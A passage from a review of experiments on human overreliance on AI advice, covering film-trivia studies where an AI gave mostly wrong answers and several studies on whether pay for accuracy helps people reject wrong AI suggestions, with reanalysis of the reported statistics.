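| Animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* | Boar; crocodile; wolf | Sea monster, griffin, dragon or bird |
| Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* | Finger waves; two braided buns; loose waves | A braid around the head |
| Team uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* | Blue; yellow; white with dark blue trim | White and red, or either colour |
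| Monica's vehicle in *Like a Cat on a Highway* | Fiat 500; Alfa Romeo; Fiat 600 | A Toyota, or just "a car" |
| Colour of the turtle in *Momo* | Grey; yellow; green | Green, brown or blue |
| Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* | Monkey; falcon; dove | A cat |

The green turtle is on the list of accepted answers, and a lenient marker might also accept the white shirts with blue trim. Someone who copied every AI answer would therefore get between 6% and 11% right. Some accepted answers are also easy to guess, since many people would say "a car", "a cat" or "green" without having seen the films. Some of the correct answers people gave without AI were probably guesses.

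The first two experiments had a total of 624 participants and no accuracy incentive. In one, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the other, the figures were 44% and 3%. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining. They counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer, so participants could express some doubt without being counted as declining.

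### Rewarding right answers and charging for wrong ones

Studies 2, 3 and 4 each randomly assigned more than 800 people to four groups, with or without AI and with or without an incentive. People in the incentive groups gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence after every question. Study 3 dropped the ratings and reminded the incentive groups of the payment rule on each question. Study 4 kept the reminders and displayed the AI's answer next to every question, so participants no longer chose whether to see it.

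| | No AI, flat pay | No AI, accuracy pay | AI, flat pay | AI, accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2** | | | | |
| Declined | 17.3% | 21.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Correct | 27.6% | 33.4% | 10.0% | 17.3% |
| Requests for AI, out of six | n/a | n/a | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| **Study 3** | | | | |
| Declined | 31.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Correct | 27.8% | 26.9% | 10.5% | 16.0% |
| Requests for AI, out of six | n/a | n/a | 5.3 | 4.5 |
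| **Study 4** | | | | |
| Declined | 34.5% | 39.3% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| Correct | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Requests for AI, out of six | n/a | n/a | Always shown | Always shown |

People with and without AI differed in how often they said "I don't know", and paying them for correct answers left that gap about the same. In Study 3 the gap was 30 percentage points with flat pay and 33 with the incentive. In Study 4 it was 33 points without the incentive and 32 with it.

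Pay did more for accuracy. In Study 4 it doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's advice and made no difference to people who worked alone. Measured against the no-AI group with the same pay, the harm from wrong advice fell by more than a third in both later studies, from 17 points to 11 in Study 3 and from 20 to 13 in Study 4. In Study 2 pay helped people with and without AI about equally, so the harm hardly changed. (Marcoccia and colleagues write at one point that incentives raise accuracy "specifically when AI advice is unavailable", but their figures show the reverse.)

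People who had AI and received flat pay scored roughly what they would have scored by copying every AI answer. People paid for correct answers did better, partly because they asked the AI less often. In Study 3, the average number of requests over six questions fell from 5.27 to 4.53. If people who didn't ask were right as often as people who had no AI, the drop in requests accounts for about two of the 5.5 points by which accuracy rose. The rest would come from people who asked and then overrode the answer. Study 4 supports this, since accuracy still rose there even though participants couldn't avoid the advice.

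But when an AI is nearly always wrong, a participant who ignored it on principle would do as well as one who could tell that a particular answer was unlikely, such as a boar as a figurehead.

### What the paid groups earned

The payment rule puts right, wrong and declined answers on one scale, so average earnings show how well each group used its options. The earnings calculation depends on what "correct" is a share of. It is a share of all six questions, not just those answered, because otherwise anyone who declined all six would have no score, and only one of Study 3's 843 participants lacks one.

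In Study 3, the paid group without AI got 26.9% of the questions right and declined 40.7%, which leaves 32.4% wrong. Wrong answers exceeded right ones by 5.5 percentage points. At ten cents each, that is an average loss of about half a cent a question, or $0.03 per person over the six questions. The paid group with AI got 16.0% right, declined 7.8% and got 76.2% wrong. Its members lost an average of about six cents a question, or $0.36 each, which is large compared with the basic fee of £0.30. By the same calculation, the average losses in the paid groups in Studies 2 and 4 were $0.07 and $0.04 without AI, and $0.38 and $0.39 with it.

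Applying the rule to the groups on flat pay gives an idea of the incentive's effect. In Study 3, their answers would have cost them $0.08 without AI and $0.46 with it. Access to the AI would therefore have cost them 39 cents, compared with the 33 cents it cost people whose pay did depend on their answers.

Every paid group would have done better by declining all six questions, which earns zero. The option to decline also weakens the objection about unmotivated participants, because someone who cares only about finishing quickly can leave the box blank. Asking the AI, reading its reply and typing the answer takes longer, yet people on flat pay in Study 2 asked it on more than five of the six questions. They may have felt that a researcher who asks a question expects an answer, or that a researcher who supplies a tool expects people to use it.

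### Confidence in the wrong answers

At these payoffs, participants should expect to gain money by answering whenever they are more than 50% confident. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Treated as a probability, that rating implies an expected gain of 4.7 cents a question, or about $0.28 in total, but they actually lost about $0.38. Answering was the right choice given their confidence, so their mistake may have been overconfidence, which higher pay alone would not correct.

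Without AI, people in Study 2 had a fair idea of how little they knew. Their confidence averaged 29.6 on flat pay, where they got 27.6% right, and 37.7 with the incentive, where they got 33.4% right. With AI, confidence averaged 75.9 on flat pay and 73.5 with the incentive, but accuracy was only 10.0% and 17.3%. The difference of about two points in AI users' confidence could easily be chance. The incentive gave people a reason to withhold doubtful answers, but the AI had impaired their ability to judge which answers were doubtful, which Koriat and Goldsmith call monitoring.

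Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer from AI lowers the confidence threshold at which people choose to answer. That may be true, but the confidence ratings can be explained without it. The paid group without AI answered 79% of the questions, and its average confidence was 37.7. If everyone had answered only when at least 50% sure, the average would have been 39 or more, so some people were already answering below the threshold that the payoffs justify. Someone whose confidence AI has raised to 74 will answer whether their threshold is that low or much higher. To find out whether AI lowers the threshold, researchers would have to compare how often equally confident people with and without AI decline to answer.

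In another study, announced by UC Irvine (2025), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and his colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are. People judged the answers' accuracy better when the model's wording conveyed how uncertain it was. Step 3.5 Flash conveyed hardly any uncertainty, and even named the model year of a Fiat that the character in the film doesn't drive.

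Access to a source of answers can also make people more likely to say "I don't know". Evan Risko and colleagues at the University of Waterloo asked about 100 people general-knowledge questions and gave half of them access to the internet. That half was about 5% more likely to say they didn't know, according to Fortune's *Internet making people doubt themselves* (2015). One explanation in the University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* is that going online gave people a chance to confirm an answer or satisfy their curiosity. Timing may explain why the film experiments found the opposite. For people who have yet to search, saying "I don't know" is a step towards finding out. In the film experiments, people could read the AI's answer before deciding whether to give one, and by then they no longer felt ignorant.

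The explanation from belief doesn't fit all the results, though. In both studies where people could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked less often when their pay depended on the answer. A participant who thinks the AI is right three times in four, and knows that she would be right about one time in three, has more reason to ask when money is at stake. Some participants must have reconsidered how reliable the AI was, or whether they needed it. A deduction for wrong answers might itself have suggested that wrong answers were likely.

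The ratings are also only a rough measure of what people believed, because nobody was paid to rate their confidence honestly and a person who has just typed an answer may want to stand by it. The average of 73.5 gives little information about how the ratings were spread. Some paid AI users must have rated their confidence below 50 on some questions, but as a group they declined to answer fewer than 2% of the questions.

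Capraro told IBM that participants' behaviour looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". He contrasted this with the usual finding that people give human advice too little weight. The comparison needs some care because none of the five experiments had a human adviser. Most of the older research also asked for numerical estimates, which people can move partway towards the advice. The film questions force an all-or-nothing choice, so a person who trusted the AI only slightly more than her own guess would appear to defer to it completely.

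### Did AI blunt the effect of money?

Before Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that pay would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available. The prediction failed in all three studies. The effect of pay, measured in percentage points, did not differ significantly between the conditions with and without AI.

The same results look different when expressed as odds, which are the number of questions declined for each one answered. The odds in this table come from the group averages above.

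| | Change with pay, no AI | Change with pay, AI | Odds multiplied by, no AI | Odds multiplied by, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | +4 points | 0 points | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Study 3 | +9 points | +6 points | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Study 4 | +5 points | +6 points | 1.2 | 6.3 |

In the two later studies, pay had broadly similar effects with and without AI when measured in percentage points. Measured in odds, its effect was much larger with AI, the reverse of what the researchers predicted, though Study 2 showed no such difference.

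The two scales give different results because people with AI hardly ever declined to answer when nothing was at stake, and their rate could not go below zero. If pay multiplies everyone's odds of declining by 1.5, a group that declines 32% of questions rises to 41%, a gain of nine points, while a group that declines 1.7% rises to 2.5%, a gain of less than one point. Measured in points, AI would seem to have almost cancelled the effect of pay, even though pay changed both groups' odds by the same factor. If pay instead adds nine points to everyone's rate, the second group should reach about 11%. In Study 3 it reached 7.8%, well above 2.5% and somewhat below 11%.

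The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points are more useful to an employer who wants staff to admit ignorance more often, and six points is a small gain when people without AI decline 40% of the time. The odds are more informative about whether people with AI are indifferent to money, and they suggest that those people were not. But when almost nobody declines, a few responses can change the odds a lot. The 1.7% in Study 3 comes from only about 20 responses, and any blank boxes or random typing among them count as declining.

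Even when the effect of pay is measured in points, Study 3's failure to find a difference does not show that there was none. The study's estimate is that AI reduced the effect by about three points, but given the standard error, the true change could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 11 points to an increase of five. Pay added nine points without AI, so it is possible that AI eliminated the effect.

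Study 2 was the exception, because pay had almost no effect on how often AI users declined to answer. It had no reminders of the payment rule, so people may have forgotten that a wrong answer would cost them money. It was also the only study that asked for confidence ratings, and people without AI declined far less often in it than in the other four. Perhaps people who can rate their confidence at 10 out of 100 feel less need to write "I don't know". Both explanations rest on comparing separate studies, which differ in other ways too.

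### Where else participants may have looked

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people checked the advice elsewhere. Style and Jerit (2020) discuss research on online surveys in which respondents look up the answers to factual questions, because nobody is watching and a right answer makes them look more competent. Payment gives people another reason to do this, so paid participants who overrode the AI may have recognised a bad answer or may have looked up the right one.

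The groups without AI offer a partial check on whether pay led people to look up answers, since they had the same reason to do so. Pay raised their accuracy by six points in Study 2 but not at all in Studies 3 and 4, the two studies in which pay helped AI users more than people working alone. If pay had made everyone search more, the groups without AI would have improved in those studies too. But people may be more likely to search when they see a doubtful AI answer than when they see an empty box.

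Another chatbot would often have given the right answer. Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to three commercial models in July 2026 and present the replies as examples of hallucination. But by their own list of accepted answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right, missing only the question about Monica's car. Participants used to such systems had good reason to be 74% confident in an AI's answer. They were badly wrong about the AI in the experiment, whose name they never learned, but not necessarily about chatbots in general.

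The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when an AI is usually right. They see no reason why the effect should be limited to films, and expect it on any subject where an AI readily gives a confident answer. That is plausible, but all five experiments used the same six questions. People may be more willing to trust their own judgment on subjects they know well, or to admit ignorance where a mistake could hurt someone.

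The stakes were also tiny, which gave people little reason to check the AI's answers. A participant who is 74% sure of an answer, and who could find the right one by searching, would gain about five cents on average from the search. Few people would look for a still from an Italian comedy for that amount. If a right answer earned a dollar and a wrong one lost a dollar, the same search would be worth about 53 cents. Larger stakes might therefore reduce deference on questions whose answers people can look up, even if they didn't make unsupported answers less convincing.

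A registered trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, measures belief more directly. Participants state how accurate they think the AI and they themselves are, under an incentive-compatible payment rule. The researchers also measure how much participants would pay for access to the AI. They expect people with AI to attempt more tasks, as participants did in the film experiments. They also expect people to pay more for the AI when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues' participants asked for free advice less often once mistakes cost them money.

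## Checking AI suggestions for a bonus

In many jobs, software supplies an answer and a person approves or corrects it. Approving usually takes one click, while checking means reading a document or searching the web, so low effort is an especially plausible reason for missed errors. Researchers have varied the pay in several such tasks, and money helped people resist wrong suggestions in some comparisons but not in others.

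### Mazes with a marked path

Vasconcelos and colleagues found the clearest benefit. They showed 114 people large mazes, each with four exits, only one of which connected to the start. An AI suggested an exit for each maze and was sometimes wrong. Each correct answer earned $0.01 in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. Everyone also received $4 for about 20 minutes' work.

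Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong exits when the bonus was larger. The published estimate appears to be in log odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit fell by about 60%, with a plausible range of 34% to 77%.

The earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile fits this result. In a practice round, the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time. If a participant expected the same error rate in the paid rounds, and checking always led her to the right exit, then checking was worth a fifth of the stakes to her, or 10 cents with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one. If she valued her time at the basic fee of 20 cents a minute, it was worth spending up to 30 seconds tracing a maze for the larger bonus, but less than one second for the smaller one.

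Making errors easier to see had a larger effect than money. Half of the participants saw only the suggested exit, and the others also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. Showing the line cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about 92%. In a small exploratory study with flat pay, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. A written list of steps ("left, up, right") helped no more than the suggested exit alone, presumably because the list was tedious to follow through the maze.

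The bonus experiment had no flat-pay group, so it shows only that people deferred to the AI less when offered 50 cents than when offered one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave each person both bonuses because people judge a sum of money by comparison. But someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may take an offer of one cent as a sign that accuracy no longer matters, so part of the difference could come from the small bonus making people careless.

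### Emissions figures and a prize for the top tenth

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task closer to office work and found that pay had no consistent effect. Their 2,784 participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct, and were scored on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

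Everyone earned £1.95. Just before the task, half of the participants also read that the most accurate 10% would get a further £0.75. This group rejected slightly more suggestions, including correct ones, but was no more accurate. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a bonus effect of two percentage points, because it found a statistically significant difference of that size in another comparison. People who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion scored 68%, against 66% for people who only had to reject it.

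How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of people who rejected it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| Broke the rules on which emissions count | 31% |

A person can catch altered digits just by comparing two numbers. Errors of definition are harder to catch, because the person has to notice, for instance, that a figure leaves out part of the company. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants still had to understand and apply them. On another table, the AI's figure was correct, but participants had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see this, and only 21% got it right.

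Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best and were limited by the difficulty of the task. The low scores on the two hardest tables support this. However, people also missed about a fifth of the more visible errors, which they could have caught by looking again. If each of the four wrong figures contained a different type of error, catching the three easier ones every time would have raised average accuracy from about 67% to 76%. Lack of skill therefore can't fully explain why the bonus had no effect.

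Beck and colleagues also consider whether the prize was too small or seemed out of reach. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, less than 4% of the basic fee. It also did little to reward the care most participants could have taken. Going by the catch rates, and treating the tables as independent, about a fifth of people would get at least six of the seven tables right. The winning tenth would then all have got at least one of the two hardest right, so someone who carefully checked every digit but didn't understand the accounting rules would win nothing.

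There is some evidence that effort mattered. People who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, possibly to avoid the extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so some may have looked more carefully before disagreeing.

About 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view missed more of the wrong figures and were less accurate. This is only a correlation, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start did not make them more careful later. As far as the paper describes, they received no feedback, so some may not have realised that those suggestions were wrong.

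### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

In *Bias in the Loop*, everyone saw an AI suggestion, so the results can't show whether the suggestions made people less accurate than they would have been alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, included people who worked without AI help. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate, and could search the web. An AI fact-checker had already judged the same sentences. The main comparisons used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

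The researchers showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to different groups, and later tested two of these forms of assistance with a bonus:

- The *evidence-only* form listed the searches the AI had made, the results, and word-for-word quotations from web pages. It gave no opinion on whether the sentence was accurate.
- The *full* form added the AI's reasoning about each claim and its verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. It left out the AI's confidence score.

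Participants earned an hourly rate, and those in the bonus groups earned a bonus equal to that rate if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. The table shows accuracy with each form of assistance. The approximate figures come from combining the published averages and odds, so they are less certain than the others.

| | AI right, no bonus | AI wrong, no bonus | AI wrong, bonus |
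|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% | About 66% |
| Full output | 86% | About 45% | About 40% |

Jain and colleagues define overreliance by comparing people with and without assistance on sentences the AI got wrong. By this measure, the full output caused overreliance whether or not people were offered the bonus. The harm looks larger with the bonus, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence-only form caused no detectable harm under either kind of pay.

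The bonus seemed to help people who worked alone. On the sentences the AI got wrong, which were also harder for people, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and it was one of many comparisons. Over all 280 sentences, their accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be due to chance. In both assisted groups, average accuracy was slightly, but not significantly, lower with the bonus.

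The unassisted bonus group worked at the same time as the groups without a bonus, but the two assisted bonus groups worked a week later. Something other than the bonus may therefore have differed between the assisted groups with and without one. But timing can't easily explain why only the full output did harm, because both assisted bonus groups worked in the same week.

The bonus may also have been a weaker incentive than an extra hour's pay suggests. People rated about 14 sentences an hour, and with 14 ratings they needed 12 correct answers to reach 80%. Someone who is right 67% of the time has an 11% chance of doing that. If she works harder and gets 72% right, her chance rises to 20%. The extra effort is worth about 9% of an hour's pay on average, or five to six minutes' pay.

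The bonus made participants work more slowly, adding about as much time when they saw the AI's full output as when they had no assistance. The extra time evidently didn't help them find the AI's mistakes. Perhaps they used it to read the AI's reasoning more closely, or to look for sources that agreed with its verdict.

Practice may have helped more than money. In a later round without a bonus, when many participants had more experience, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences rose by almost seven points, to 74.1%. The bonus was associated with an increase of 1.6 points. However, the comparison between rounds wasn't randomised, and better fact-checkers may have been more likely to come back.

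### Hotel reviews that people could not judge

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) presented the bonus as money participants could lose. Participants read 16 hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or fake. They answered alone, saw an AI's classification and then answered again. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half of them, but didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

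One group received flat pay. The other group started with a possible bonus of $2 for eight of the reviews and lost $0.80 for each wrong answer. For the remaining eight reviews, the possible bonus was $1, and each wrong answer reduced it by $0.10. Nobody learned during the task which answers were right. After excluding inattentive participants and other poor data, the researchers had results from 85 people.

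Haduong and Smith found that participants paid for correct answers discounted wrong advice more often at high stakes than at low stakes. But even at high stakes, they were no better at keeping a right answer in the face of wrong advice than people on flat pay (p = 0.995), and at low stakes they were significantly worse.

Paying people for correct answers did make them more willing to accept *good* advice. At high stakes, they changed a wrong first answer after correct advice more often than people on flat pay. People paid for correct answers also changed more of their answers overall, 16.3% against 11.6%. But their final accuracy was 49%, compared with 48% for people on flat pay, and both figures are close to chance.

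The acceptance rule implies that a bonus gives people who are guessing more reason to follow an AI they think does better than chance. Several participants wrote that they had guessed, and five said they found AI trustworthy. If paid participants followed the AI more often but couldn't tell its good advice from its bad, they would gain on some reviews and lose on others.

In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its classification. Participants offered a bonus were worse at resisting wrong advice than those on flat pay, although the difference was significant only at low stakes. When Haduong and Smith combined the two experiments, the difference was significant overall.

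These differences are very small. In the regression tables, the average rate of resisting wrong advice is 7% to 10%, which seems too low, because people who change only 12% to 16% of their answers should nearly always keep a right one. The calculation may have used a different denominator from the definition, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their size.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the threat of a loss works better than the promise of a gain, because every bonus took the form of a possible loss. The high-stakes bonus was easy to lose entirely, since three wrong answers were enough and a person guessing on eight reviews would get four wrong on average.

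### Why the results differ

The four papers differ in several ways at once:

| | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Beck and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Haduong and Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the exit of a maze | Check emissions figures | Fact-check sentences | Spot fake hotel reviews |
| Payment rule | Piece rate | Prize for the most accurate 10% | Bonus for at least 80% accuracy | Bonus that shrinks with each error |
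| Stakes | $0.01 or $0.50 a maze | £0.75 for the whole task | An hour's pay for the whole task | $0.10 or $0.80 a review, until the bonus runs out |
| Feedback | In practice only | None reported | None reported during rating | None |
| Comparison | Small and large bonus, same people | Bonus and flat pay, different people | Bonus and hourly pay, different people | Flat pay and bonus, different people; small and large bonus, same people |
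| Could people find the errors? | Yes, by tracing the path | Usually, except errors of definition | Often, by searching the web | Hardly ever |
| Result | Accepted fewer wrong exits at $0.50 | No consistent effect | Full output still did harm; evidence alone did not | Resisted wrong advice better at high stakes than at low, but no better than with flat pay |

Feedback can't explain the disagreement, because none of the experiments seems to have given it while money was at stake. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, by contrast, everyone who got the bonus also got feedback. But the practice round with the mazes may have mattered, because it gave participants a chance to learn that the AI made mistakes. Those who had learned this had a reason to check once a right answer was worth 50 cents.

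The size of the bonus alone doesn't explain the results either. An hour's pay is more than anyone could earn from a single maze, but fact-checkers offered that bonus were still misled by wrong verdicts. How directly each correct answer is tied to the money may matter more. A maze solver knew that one more correct answer would earn her 50 cents. People checking emissions had to guess whether one more would put them in the top tenth, and fact-checkers had to guess whether it would get them to 80%.

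Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments fit this explanation, since a known amount of money depended on each answer and the pay made AI users more accurate. But money also depended on each answer in the hotel review task, and people there resisted wrong advice no better than people on flat pay.

Another explanation is that bonuses help when people can find the AI's error. This fits the results for mazes, where anyone can trace a path, and for hotel reviews, where people were mostly guessing. People who reject a wrong suggestion may still not know the right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared forms of AI assistance. On questions where the AI had low confidence, 61.0% of participants adopted its suggestion when it was wrong, and those who rejected it were right only 28.9% of the time.

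But the ability to find errors doesn't explain everything. The emissions prize did not noticeably help people catch altered digits, which most of them could see. The fact-checkers are an even clearer exception. People with the full output could search the web and earn the same bonus as people working alone, but on the sentences the AI got wrong, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 67% for people without assistance. Seeing the AI's verdict apparently led many of them away from the right answer.

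This could be because participants believed the verdict, or because having an answer on the screen made further searching seem unnecessary. The bonus should reduce the second problem more than the first, but the threshold may have made the bonus too weak. Asking participants, before they searched for themselves, how likely they thought the verdict was to be right would help distinguish the two explanations.

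The results also differ by type of comparison. In both experiments that showed the same people a small and a large bonus, participants resisted wrong AI advice better when the bonus was large. In these four papers, none of the comparisons between people who were offered a bonus and others who weren't showed that pay improved resistance to wrong advice. A person who sees both bonuses will almost certainly notice that some answers are worth more than others, and may save her effort for those.

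In the hotel experiment, the large bonus looked better than the small one only because people with the small bonus did worse than people on flat pay. The same could be true of the mazes, and we can't rule it out without a flat-pay group. However, pay still helped in the film experiments, which compared different people, so it can help without a contrast between two bonuses, at least when the AI is nearly always wrong.

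The data can't show which of these differences matters most, because several of them occur together. In the maze task, errors were visible, people knew how much each correct answer would pay, and the experiment compared two bonuses. The emissions task offered a prize only to the most accurate tenth, didn't compare two bonuses, and included some errors that few people could recognise. Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the payment rules between the tasks. If a prize for the most accurate tenth had no effect on maze solvers, and 50 pence per table made people catch more altered digits in the emissions task, the payment rule would be the likely reason for the different results. If people still missed as many altered digits at 50 pence per table, the cause would have to be something else.

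## Changing the pay contract

An employer who wants good decisions from people working with an AI could pay them for correct answers, for beating their colleagues, for deciding without the AI, or for each service they provide. Some researchers have compared such contracts within a single task, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the payment rule.

### Three contracts for estimating prices

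In an experiment published in *Management Science* in January 2026, Greiner and colleagues asked nearly 1,500 people to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna from a photo, a description, review scores and a map. A third worked alone. The others made a first estimate, saw a prediction from an algorithm trained on real Viennese listings, and then gave a final estimate. Participants received flat pay, individual performance pay or tournament pay.

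Individual performance pay and tournament pay both made people rely more on the algorithm. Individual performance pay raised the weight of advice (how far people moved towards it) by 14 percentage points on the first apartment and 9 on later ones. Tournament pay raised it by 6 or 7 points on later apartments.

Participants on flat pay relied on the algorithm too little, so incentive pay moved them in the right direction. Real prices followed the algorithm's predictions closely, and a participant's own first estimate added almost no information beyond the prediction. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the experiment by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, contrasts this increase in reliance with the finding of Arkes and colleagues that paid participants abandoned a useful rule.

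Overconfidence might explain part of the contrast, since people who trust their own judgment should rely on it more when accuracy earns a bonus. Performance pay raised the weight of advice by 8 points among overconfident participants and by 15 points among the others, though the difference could be chance. But even the overconfident group relied more on the algorithm. Participants had read that it was trained on thousands of listings, which may have persuaded them that its estimates would be better than their own.

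The description of the algorithm affected how much people relied on its advice too. About half of the people with advice read that the algorithm also drew on five experts familiar with the local property market. Among people on flat pay, this description raised the weight of advice on the first apartment by 9 points. Performance pay added only about 3 points more for people who read it, compared with 14 points for people who read the plain description.

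Performance pay also made people work longer, but mostly before they saw any advice. People in the advice groups spent about six seconds more on their first estimate of each apartment and only one second more on the final one. On flat pay, people who expected advice spent 5.8 seconds less on the first estimate than people who worked alone. With performance pay, the difference was 4.1 seconds, a change small enough to be chance. People seem to have put slightly less effort into their first estimates when they expected advice, and performance pay did not clearly prevent this.

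The extra reliance did not make final estimates reliably more accurate. On the last five apartments, having the algorithm's advice reduced the average error about twenty times as much as tournament pay did, and individual performance pay made almost no difference. The earlier summary had claimed that incentives improved performance both with and without advice. Participants differed so much in their first estimates and in their use of advice that a modest average shift was hard to detect. When the researchers recalculated the final estimates by applying each group's average weight on advice to everyone in it, individual performance pay reduced the error significantly, but tournament pay did not.

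The experiment doesn't test whether people reject bad advice, because the algorithm was usually more accurate than the participants. If its prediction for one apartment had been badly wrong, the same increase in reliance would have moved paid participants' estimates further from the true price.

### A bonus for deciding alone

Someone paid for accuracy can still earn the money by copying the AI. Holstein and colleagues therefore tested a contract that pays extra for a right answer when the participant hasn't accepted the AI's suggestion. They add this bonus, θ, to the acceptance rule. A person should now accept the AI's answer when

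**P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β).**

The effort of solving the task, λ, makes her willing to accept a less accurate AI. The bonus she expects from solving it, θ × P_H, raises the accuracy she requires. The two effects cancel when θ = λ/P_H, and she then accepts only an AI that is at least as accurate as she is. If she is right half of the time and values her effort at 1p, the ideal bonus is 2p. With a larger bonus, she can earn more by rejecting an AI that is more accurate than she is.

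The researchers randomly assigned 180 people on Prolific to three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, shown as one of four levels. They could accept the label or label the image themselves, which opened a second screen without the AI's label.

The standard group earned 6p for each right answer, however they reached it. A second group earned a uniform bonus across all images. A third group earned a larger bonus, but only on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50%. Everyone could earn at most £1.80 from right answers, so the ordinary reward was reduced to fund the bonuses. The last column of this table shows the rule applied to the person who is right half the time and values her effort at 1p.

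| Contract | Pay for a right answer by accepting | Pay for a right answer by solving | She accepts an AI that is right at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | 6p | 33% of the time |
| Uniform bonus | 3p | 6p | 67% |
| Targeted bonus, AI unsure | 3p | 9p | Never |
| Targeted bonus, AI confident | 3p | 3p | 17% |

Neither bonus contract gives her the ideal threshold of 50%. Under the uniform bonus, she rejects the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time, although she would be right only 50% of the time herself. Under the targeted bonus, she relies on the AI too little when its confidence is low and too much when its confidence is high, because halving the ordinary reward also halves the stakes.

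Holstein and colleagues chose a large bonus because they expected each image to take 20 seconds to solve. At that rate, someone who solved every image would complete only 15 in the time allowed, so they set the uniform bonus to let this person earn as much as someone who accepted everything. But the uniform-bonus group chose to solve most images and still completed 26.9 on average, taking no more than about 11 seconds per image. Solving took less time than the researchers had expected, so the bonus probably overpaid for it.

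Participants responded strongly. The standard group accepted 50.5% of the AI's suggestions, the uniform-bonus group 13.0% and the targeted-bonus group 19.9%. Yet the share of right answers was 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI did better than people on ten, worse on ten and about equally well on the other ten, and the results differ between these kinds:

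| | Standard | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI does better than people** | | | |
| Accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Correct | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| **About equal** | | | |
| Accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Correct | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| **People do better than the AI** | | | |
| Accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

There was little overreliance for the bonuses to reduce. On the images where people do better than the AI, the standard group already accepted fewer than a quarter of its suggestions, probably partly because they could see the AI's confidence. Acceptance fell mostly on the other images, where accepting was reasonable.

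### What the significance tests counted

Holstein and colleagues report that the uniform bonus significantly lowered accuracy and the targeted bonus significantly raised it, both with p < 0.001. Such low p-values would be surprising for differences of one percentage point between groups of 60 people, which here are effects of about 0.10 and 0.09 standard deviations. For two groups of n people each, the t statistic is roughly the effect in standard deviations multiplied by √(n/2), and it usually has to reach about 2 to be significant. For an effect of 0.09 and groups of 60, it is about 0.5.

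The reported t statistics are 6.0 and 5.0. Effects this small would need about 7,000 people per group to produce those values. Even counting every labelled image as a separate person would give only about 1,500 per group.

The weights in the analysis probably explain the discrepancy. Some participants completed more images than others, so the researchers gave more weight to people whose results they could estimate more precisely. Each participant's weight was the number of images they completed divided by p(1 − p), where p is their share of right answers. Someone who completed 25 images and got 64% right has a weight of about 109. Sixty such weights add up to roughly 6,500, which is close to the number that the t statistics imply. The tests seem to have treated the sum of the weights as the number of observations, but giving some participants more weight, though legitimate, doesn't increase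 the sample size.

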